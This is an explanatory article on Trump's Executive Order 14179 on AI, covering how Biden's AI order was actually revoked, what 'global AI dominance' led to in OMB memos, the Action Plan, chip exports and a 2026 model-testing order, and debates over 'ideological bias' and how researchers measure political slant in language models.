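# Executive Order 14179: Trump's January 2025 order on "global AI dominance" and AI "free from ideological bias"

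## How Biden's AI order was revoked, and what the January order added

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office. In the roughly two-page order, he made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and asked for an action plan to achieve it. He also told officials to review what agencies had done under President Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order. The opening paragraph calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias", an idea the White House turned into a rule for federal buyers six months later.

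Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, in a separate document that came before Executive Order 14179, though many descriptions credit the later order with the revocation. The longest section of Executive Order 14179 deals with the aftermath of the revocation, and it is hard to follow for readers who don't know that the revocation came first.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute defines them, but presidents have used them since George Washington asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on power the president has from the Constitution or by delegation from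 Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* adds that an order that directly conflicts with a statute usually has no legal effect.

A president who wants to bind private companies, and not just government staff, generally needs authority from a statute. The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but undoing what agencies did under it can take longer because they have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. Richards notes that courts can set aside an agency's action if it conflicts with the governing statute, even when the agency was carrying out a president's order.

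### What the Biden order required

The Biden order, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, consisted mostly of tasks for the government. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists it as one that "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector".

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI-related cyber risks. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find weak points in government software. Other officials had to draw up a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders and report on ways to label AI-generated content. All of these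 deadlines fell before August 2024.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order set out the duties on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term covered any broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or that someone could easily make very good, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert produce a biological weapon. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

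A company over the line had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company secured them
- how the model had done in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

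Commerce had proposed a rule for the first of these duties but had not finalized it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in September 2024, covering large models and computing clusters. Companies would have had to report every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

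*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet for the January 2025 order, accuses Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". "Control" seems the wrong word for section 4.2. Companies didn't need permission or a passing test result to train or release a model. They had to report, and the 10²⁶ threshold limited that duty to very large training runs. The fact sheet also mentions burdens on companies "deploying" AI, but nothing in section 4.2 applies to a business that only uses someone else's model. Whether the reports were unnecessary is a policy judgment.

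The charge is stronger if one reads the Biden order as a first step. Section 4.3 told senior officials to work toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Section 4.4 asked Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Biden also named "rigorous regulation" among the means of protecting civil rights. A company could reasonably have expected binding rules to follow, but these clauses directed officials to prepare rules, and it had nothing to comply with until an agency acted.

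### Which order revoked it

Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The Biden order is listed at section 2(ggg), among 78 executive actions revoked by that section. The reasons given at the start of Order 14148 concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI, so Trump gave no AI-specific reason for the revocation until three days later.

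The January order does not itself revoke Biden's AI order. The phrase "hereby revoked" appears nowhere in the text, and in section 5(a) Trump refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", treating the revocation as already done.

Trump later confirmed in a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson that the Biden order "was revoked by Executive Order 14148". Congress printed the letter, dated March 17, 2025, as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden had sent his order to Congress, in a document printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, because its clauses on cloud providers relied on a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks. Trump therefore reported the revocation too, and added that the emergency "remains in effect". The official note in the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, also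 attributes the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148.

The confusion comes largely from the White House. Its January 23 fact sheet lists revoking the Biden order first among the things "today's executive order" does. The purpose section of the January order (section 1, which gives reasons but no instructions) contains the sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". A hurried reader would take that for the revocation itself, though it can also be read as a loose description of the review that section 5 sets up. Then in December 2025, Trump wrote in Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, that "pursuant to" the January order "I revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry", which contradicts the letter to the Speaker.

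Journalists and officials elsewhere repeated the error. Government Technology's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* gives both versions a few lines apart, reporting that Trump rescinded the Biden order "earlier this week" and that the new order is "formally revoking" it. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) correctly describes "a process for revoking actions taken under" the Biden order. *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry in a policy database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, still contained several errors in June 2026. It dates the signing to January 20 and lists among the key provisions the "immediate revocation" of the Biden order "and all actions taken under it".

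This makes little difference to the Biden order itself, which ended three days earlier than many people think. If a later president cancelled only the January order, the Biden order would still be revoked, because the revocation is in another document. That probably won't matter soon, but the OECD's last few words do matter, because they suggest that agency guidance disappeared overnight.

### What happened to the work done under it

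Revoking an executive order ends its instructions but does not automatically undo what agencies have already produced under them. Guidelines remain published, and memoranda remain in force until someone with authority withdraws them.

Trump had dealt with this problem once already. Section 3(b) of the rescissions order told the directors of two White House councils, on domestic policy and on economics, to review everything agencies had done under all 78 revoked actions and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. The January order gave the AI work a review of its own, with different reviewers and a specific test. Section 5(a) runs as follows:

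1. Three White House officials (the president's assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) immediately review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions that agencies took under the Biden order.
2. Together with the heads of the relevant agencies, they identify the actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy section, which is the single sentence on "global AI dominance".
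3. The agency heads then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. If an agency cannot finish that immediately, it grants whatever exemptions the existing rules allow in the meantime.

The second step covers any action that "may be" an obstacle, which is a low standard, and one sentence about dominance leaves the reviewers a lot of room to decide what counts as an obstacle. The third step is more cautious, and the option to "propose" a change fits the procedures agencies must follow before altering a regulation. Trump set no deadline for the review and did not ask the reviewers to publish their findings, so the order itself does not provide for a public list of which actions were dropped or kept.

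Nothing in these four steps automatically cancels an agency's action. The White House fact sheet is wrong about the revocation, but it correctly says that agencies are to revise or rescind only actions "inconsistent with enhancing America's leadership in AI".

Two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI are the clearest examples of policies that stayed in effect after Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20. They came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management. In section 5(b) of the January order, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise them, which would have been pointless if the revocation had already cancelled them. They remained in effect until OMB issued new ones in April 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Commerce Department set up after the Biden order, also continued after the revocation. Commerce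 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The president's instruction to Commerce to require reports on the largest models ended immediately, without a review, because it existed only in the Biden order. The proposed rule of September 2024 lost one of its two main legal bases the same day. The other is the Defense Production Act, a statute that no executive order can repeal, so a later president could give Commerce the same instruction.

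Agencies may have moved faster than the law required. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Government Technology that the repeal had already led federal agencies to freeze work on AI policies, and called the January order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. That is one advocate's account from the first week. In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, pointed out that state and local governments could keep using Biden-era guidance documents whatever the federal government did.

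### An early forecast

On January 21, between the two orders, Frazier (2025) predicted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, a short note for the legal site Lawfare, that any new AI order from Trump would "likely omit safeguards related to privacy, misinformation, and bias". Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas at Austin, based this on the Republican platform, which called for speeding up AI research and deployment.

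Two days later the forecast proved correct. The January order has no clause on privacy, misinformation, or discrimination by AI systems. Discrimination is the sense of "bias" that fits the safeguards in the Biden order, while the new order refers to "ideological bias". The forecast covered only what a new order would contain, however. Omitting safeguards from the new order did not remove them from older documents, and the OMB memoranda were still in force when Trump signed it.

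Frazier also noticed that Biden's order of January 14, 2025, on data centers and the energy to run them, was missing from the list of 78, and suggested that Trump may have kept it because he wanted the AI sector to grow. Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in section 4 of an order on data-center permits, whose text Counsel Stack also reproduces. The new order offers data-center builders financial support and faster environmental reviews, which fits Frazier's explanation.

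## What "global AI dominance" means and what it led to

The policy section of the January order is a single sentence that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "dominance" appears nowhere else in the order, and section 3 defines only "artificial intelligence".

This matters because Trump made the stated policy the test for the work that followed. Officials had to check old agency actions against it in the section 5(a) review, revise two OMB memoranda to fit it, and write an action plan to achieve it. To do so, they had to either define dominance or find a way to avoid defining it.

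### Four possible meanings

Officials and commentators have described the goal in at least four ways:

- Having the best models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, an article for Lawfare, take dominance to mean "developing and deploying the most capable models" faster and more widely than adversaries do.
- Having the most customers. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials propose exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance.
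- Having the stronger military. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, quotes the policy section in its AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".
- Setting the standards that other countries follow. The Action Plan's authors want American AI to be "the gold standard for AI worldwide", and want US diplomats to oppose burdensome AI rules in international bodies.

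The Action Plan claims that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. In this view, market share leads to the other advantages. The plan gives no argument for this, and it isn't obviously true. A country could have the best models while much of the world runs cheaper ones from elsewhere.

The January order's title uses "leadership", a weaker word than "dominance". *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order from Trump's first term (2019), also used it, setting a policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI research, development and deployment. The 2025 policy keeps both verbs but replaces "leadership position" with "dominance". A leader only has to be ahead, whereas "dominance" suggests that rivals cannot catch up, or that other countries depend on the dominant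 one. The Trump quotation at the front of the Action Plan gives some support to this stronger reading, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The 2019 order was also more specific. It listed five principles, including public trust and the protection of civil liberties. The fifth was to open foreign markets for American AI "while protecting our technological advantage". The January order has no such list. The word "dominance" probably changes nothing legally, since the purpose section uses "leadership" as if it meant the same thing, and section 6 rules out using the order to sue the government.

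### Day 60: the OMB memoranda

OMB had until March 24, 2025 to revise memorandum M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the replacements on April 3, ten days late: M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

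According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the pair, they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from the Biden years. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the old and new texts and finds the continuity "more striking than the change". The details mostly favor Brookings:

| | Biden-era memoranda | April 2025 replacements |
|---|---|---|
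| Chief AI Officers, agency AI boards, lists of AI uses | Required | Still required |
| Sensitive uses | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Safeguards for those uses | Testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, a chance for humans to intervene | The same |
| Waivers | Available | Available, but agencies must publish a summary of each |
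| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 2026 |
| Vendors training commercial models on non-public government data | No explicit bar | Only with the agency's consent |

An agency must still stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements. But the new list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, which were both on the old list.

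Trump had asked OMB to revise the memoranda only "as necessary" to fit the order's policy section. OMB evidently concluded that testing and impact assessments were compatible with AI dominance. It could not have scrapped the guidance without replacing it, though, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue some.

The memoranda's clearest addition to the January order is a preference for American products. Both state that it is US policy "to buy American" in AI, and M-25-22 cites the order for this in a footnote, but the order contains no such policy. OMB seems to have taken "dominance" to mean market share and inferred the policy from that.

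### Day 180: the Action Plan

The order gave officials until July 22, 2025, to submit an action plan to the president, but did not require them to publish it. The White House released a plan on July 23, signed by the three officials Trump had assigned to develop it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They describe its contents as "policy recommendations", so most of it depends on later action by agencies.

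America's AI Action Plan is inconsistent about whether the US already has dominance. Its introduction begins by putting the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", but a few lines later it credits the January order with calling on America to "retain dominance". It later calls the US the current "global leader" in data-center construction, computing hardware and models. The plan may mean that America leads now and will dominate later, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

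The Plan has three parts, which its authors call pillars.

The first pillar of America's AI Action Plan is innovation. The plan recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funds. It also recommends that the government support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and speed up the use of AI in large organizations, where it describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck. The recommendation on ideological bias in models that the government buys is also part of this pillar. Although the plan is largely deregulatory, it calls for research into how models work internally and how to control them, partly because the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior is hard to predict.

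The next part of *America's AI Action Plan* covers infrastructure. It calls for faster permits, a bigger electricity grid, more chip factories, and more electricians to build it all. The plan's official web summary says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid, and that the "path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend".

The plan's third pillar, international diplomacy and security, calls for the US to sell its AI to allies and partners and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. Its suggestions include using features that verify a chip's location and placing new export controls on the components of chip-making machines.

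### Chip sales to China

The two halves of the third pillar conflict when the customer is China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet US export limits for that market. The administration stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The approval came about a week before the Action Plan.

The AI Action Plan says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of national security, yet the administration had just cleared a powerful chip for sale to China. The policy analyst Sam Winter-Levy criticized this combination in July 2025, in Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. He inferred that the administration valued Nvidia's market share in China more than the benefit of denying China millions of advanced chips. The article concedes that the choice is "not straightforward"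 but faults the Plan for giving officials little help in making it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered that the US should keep its adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack". On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will go on needing them, while a ban would send them to Chinese suppliers. The argument is reasonable, but Lutnick applied it to a rival, while the Plan makes it only about allies and partners, who might "turn to our rivals" if America doesn't meet their demand.

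Winter-Levy also saw much continuity with Biden. Both administrations wanted to help American AI companies grow, get agencies to use AI, and speed up permits for data centers and power. Export controls on chips had been central to AI policy since Trump's first term. If that's right, the aim changed less than the wording, and the interesting disagreements are about how to achieve it. Winter-Levy pointed to two issues that the Plan neglects. About half of PhD-level AI researchers in the US are foreign-born, but the Plan does not mention immigration. And tariffs on allies may make them less willing to depend on American technology.

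The H200 was a harder case than the H20 because it is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Trump and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged for the chips to pass through the US on their way to China so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

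In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but only under case-by-case import licenses. By then Chinese-made chips had taken over the market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

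On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, but it had approved the H200 sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

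This seems to count against the "addicted" theory, though it wasn't a clean test. Washington had stopped and restarted sales, which gave Chinese buyers a good reason to find other suppliers. So few H200s got through that it's hard to know how steady sales would have affected Nvidia's market share or Chinese AI. The order's policy section could justify both the April 2025 ban and the July sales, so it doesn't help an official choose between them.

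### Early access to new models

The same ambiguity affects safety policy. Many supporters of "global dominance" had thought government testing of new models would hinder it. In their May 2026 article, Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that testing helps, because companies and the military will be slow to adopt the strongest models until they can trust them. They suggest that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. This would resemble the reporting requirement in section 4.2 of the Biden order, which relied on the same law.

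Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that the order might "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, had phoned that morning. Parts of the industry worried that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

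Twelve days later Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409. Much of it concerns the government's own cyber defenses. The part about new models works like this:

1. Agencies have 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
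3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, get a head start on fixing their weaknesses.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can ignore the whole framework without violating the order.

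Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is "nearly identical" to a leaked draft from May. In one important change, Trump cut the draft's 90-day window for government review to 30 days, as Ferren and Nguyen explain in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

That commentary presents the order as a shift toward federal oversight, and other coverage called it a reversal. The White House denies changing course. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and promises that the US will continue "to dominate globally".

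The wording of the January order supports the White House's position. National security is one of the three goals in the policy section, and helping defenders fix software before attackers exploit it serves that goal. But the policy section equally supports the opposite decision, which Trump made in May when he put off signing to protect the US lead over China.

"Reversal" overstates the change in what the government does. The Biden order required companies to report on their largest models, while the June order requires nothing of them. Early access wasn't new, since the Commerce Department had already signed agreements with leading AI companies to test models before release. The benchmark is new. The Biden order used computing power as a proxy for danger, whereas the National Security Agency is now supposed to measure what a model can do. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*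 (2026) argues that a mandatory system would need this kind of measurement, so Trump has laid the groundwork for a system that he refused to authorize in the order.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing while the draft was on hold, concluded that voluntary review was "the ceiling" of this administration's policy. They acknowledge that a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and that officials who help choose trusted partners can favor some firms over others. They still prefer voluntary review because they think the alternative is access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

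Ferren blames the delay partly on an unresolved disagreement within the administration about how to compete with China. The administration could free companies to race ahead, take control of AI for military use, or deal with the worst risks first. Supporters of each approach could cite the order's policy section.

### The position in late 2026

In the autumn, Trump said he was open to some limits on AI but opposed robust regulation. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that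 "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These remarks are compatible if a guardrail can be as light as the June order. Trump had applied the same condition about China in May, when a 90-day review period seemed too long.

The January order still appears to be in force and unamended. The June 2026 order neither cites nor changes it, and the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack print the policy section in its original wording.

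## What "free from ideological bias" means in the January order

In the second sentence of the January order, before the dominance policy, Trump writes that to keep its lead in AI, the United States "must develop AI systems that are free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not define either term or use either again.

The sentence is in the purpose section, so it doesn't direct anyone to do anything. Its subject is "we", which could mean the government, American companies or the whole country. The order's instructions all refer to the dominance policy. A Biden-era action that encouraged political slant in chatbots would have failed the section 5(a) review only if it also hindered American dominance. One could argue that it did, since Trump presents unbiased systems as a condition of keeping the lead, but the reviewers would have had to make that argument themselves.

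### What companies have to do

The January order doesn't require companies to do anything about bias, though several early reports suggested otherwise. Government Technology reported that it "requires" AI development in the country to be free from ideological bias. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* said that "U.S. companies are to develop" such systems. GovCIO Media's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector* attributed to the order a claim, absent from its text, that earlier policies supported ideologically biased AI. The Associated Press's *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) correctly quoted the order's sentence on bias as Trump's view of what American leadership needs.

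The White House probably encouraged the misreading by stating in its fact sheet that American AI development "must be free from ideological bias", without explaining that this is a reason for the order and not a rule in it.

Under Section 6(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, its officials "or any other person". Someone who thinks a chatbot is slanted therefore can't use the order to sue its developer, or an agency for failing to act.

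Despite the clause, a person harmed by an agency's action can still sue and argue that the agency broke a statute or the Constitution. beSpacific's *CRS* quotes the Congressional Research Service's example, a claim that an order violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The bias sentence on its own gives such a plaintiff little to challenge, because it doesn't order anyone to do anything.

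### Why a purpose section can still matter

Presidents also use executive orders to "outline a policy view intended to influence the behavior of private citizens", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials read an order's stated reasons too, and they seem to have acted on those in the January order within weeks.

In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed its agreement with the outside scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that NIST told the scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This phrase combines words from the order's purpose and policy sections. NIST also dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The earlier agreement had encouraged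 researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs. The section 5(a) review may have prompted the change, but the wording about ideological bias almost certainly came from the purpose section.

A judge has also taken a purpose section seriously. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several law firms, each opening with accusations. Government lawyers called one of those openings "precatory", meaning it expresses a wish and has no legal force. The judge who struck down the order against Perkins Coie still barred officials from using the statements in its section 1. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has appealed. The comparison is limited because those statements accused a named firm and came with penalties, while the bias sentence names nobody.

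The January order's effect on companies is harder to trace, because some were already working on political balance before Trump returned to office, and the July 2025 procurement order gave companies a more direct reason to do so.

### Where the phrase came from

The Republican Party (2024) claimed in its platform that Biden's AI order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The January order's policy section mentions human flourishing but not free speech, though the fact sheet does mention free speech. Trump had already raised censorship at a rally in late 2023, where he pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One (2024). He later promised that David Sacks, his AI adviser, would steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship", according to *America Hurdles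 Towards a New, Uncertain Future in AI* (Loring, Lee and Ryan, 2025).

The platform didn't identify the left-wing ideas. The most likely candidates are section 2(d) of the Biden order, which committed AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and the tasks in section 7. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI. Housing officials had 180 days to explain how tenant-screening software could break existing law. The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing and policing. Section 7 doesn't cover political content in chatbot answers. Its tasks concern decisions about people, and much of the section deals with discrimination that was already illegal.

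Google's Gemini chatbot was a more vivid example in February 2024. It drew racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white figures to pictures of the Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable".

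Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained the historical errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the product so that a request for, say, football players would produce a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google chose to promote diversity in the images, but Raghavan wrote that the errors weren't "what we intended."

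The January order doesn't mention Gemini, but Sacks had highlighted the problem after Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI*. In July 2025 he told reporters that AI should not "pursue socially engineered agendas", which is very close to the order's wording.

### Three things people call bias

Supporters of the phrase think developers and the Biden administration were building politics into AI. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* (2025), Jipping and Malcolm of the conservative Heritage Foundation take the Biden order's language about equity and "affected communities" as a sign that Biden wanted AI to "drive an ideological agenda". They add that his order would have made models alter "truthful outputs". Section 7 of Biden's order has no such requirement, although agencies could have pushed developers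 that way through their guidance.

Critics think the phrase relabels anti-discrimination work as ideology. Smith, who runs a responsible-AI program at Berkeley, argues that calling fairness research "ideological" is "itself a political and ideological stance". In *From Progress to Peril*, Syed asks who gets to define ideological bias and worries that the lack of a definition will help officials dismantle protections.

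They are partly arguing about different things, because "bias" has at least three meanings here:

- Group bias: a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, or treats them worse.
- Political slant: a system's answers to political questions favor one side.
- Deliberate steering: a developer adjusts a system to promote a social or political outcome.

Smith's evidence is about group bias. In one study, Smith and colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and standard British English showed 9% lower comprehension and were 15% more condescending. That is a fault in the product whatever one's politics. In the January order, "ideological bias" most naturally means political slant, and "engineered social agendas" means deliberate steering. If officials read the sentence that way, it doesn't require them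 to stop looking for group bias. NIST's removal of "AI fairness" suggests that some of them read it more broadly.

Correcting group bias can look like steering, for example in hiring software. Syed recounts that Amazon once trained a model on ten years of resumes, mostly from men, and that it ranked resumes lower if they contained the word "women's". Suppose an employer tests a similar model on 100 men and 100 women who could all do the job, and it recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The developer then removes the penalty on "women's" and adjusts the scores until the model recommends 60 of each.

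If the worry is group bias, this change is a correction, because the model now wrongly rejects 40 women instead of 60. Someone worried about steering could object that engineers disliked a result and changed it to get equal numbers. "Correction" seems the better description here, because the adjusted model is also more accurate.

Now suppose the job requires a license, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold, and the model recommends exactly those 100 people. To equalize the numbers at 50 each, the developer would have to make it reject ten licensed men and recommend ten unlicensed women. The complaint about altering truthful outputs is much stronger in this case. The gap is 60 to 40 in both cases, so the gap alone doesn't show whether closing it would correct an error or impose an agenda. That depends on whether the original scores were right, and Trump's sentence gives no test for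 that.

The Gemini images fit the same pattern. Varying the ethnicity of the people shown corrects a tendency to draw only one kind of football player, but it makes a picture of Nazi soldiers historically inaccurate.

### How researchers measure political slant

Anyone outside a company can test its models for political slant by asking them political questions. Most tests find a lean to the left, but its size and which models have it depend heavily on the method.

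The largest test of users' perceptions is Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025). The three political scientists asked 24 models 30 political questions and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. On average, Google's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers as less slanted.

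These ratings measure perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. The researchers reduced that problem by choosing mostly questions about values that facts alone can't resolve, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. The results therefore can't be extended to factual questions.

Two developers have published evaluations of their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles. An OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults, including giving personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias.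 That estimate counts every response, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it understates how often bias appears in political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, where the two requests in each pair come from opposing sides of an issue. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison wasn't quite even, since Claude ran with its usual standing instructions and GPT-5 without any. The test also covered only single replies, mostly on US politics.

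Hall, who co-wrote the ratings study, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't let their own models decide what counts as biased. Anthropic checked its grader, a Claude model, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models are consistent, but both could miss the same things. Hall reports that AI graders' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

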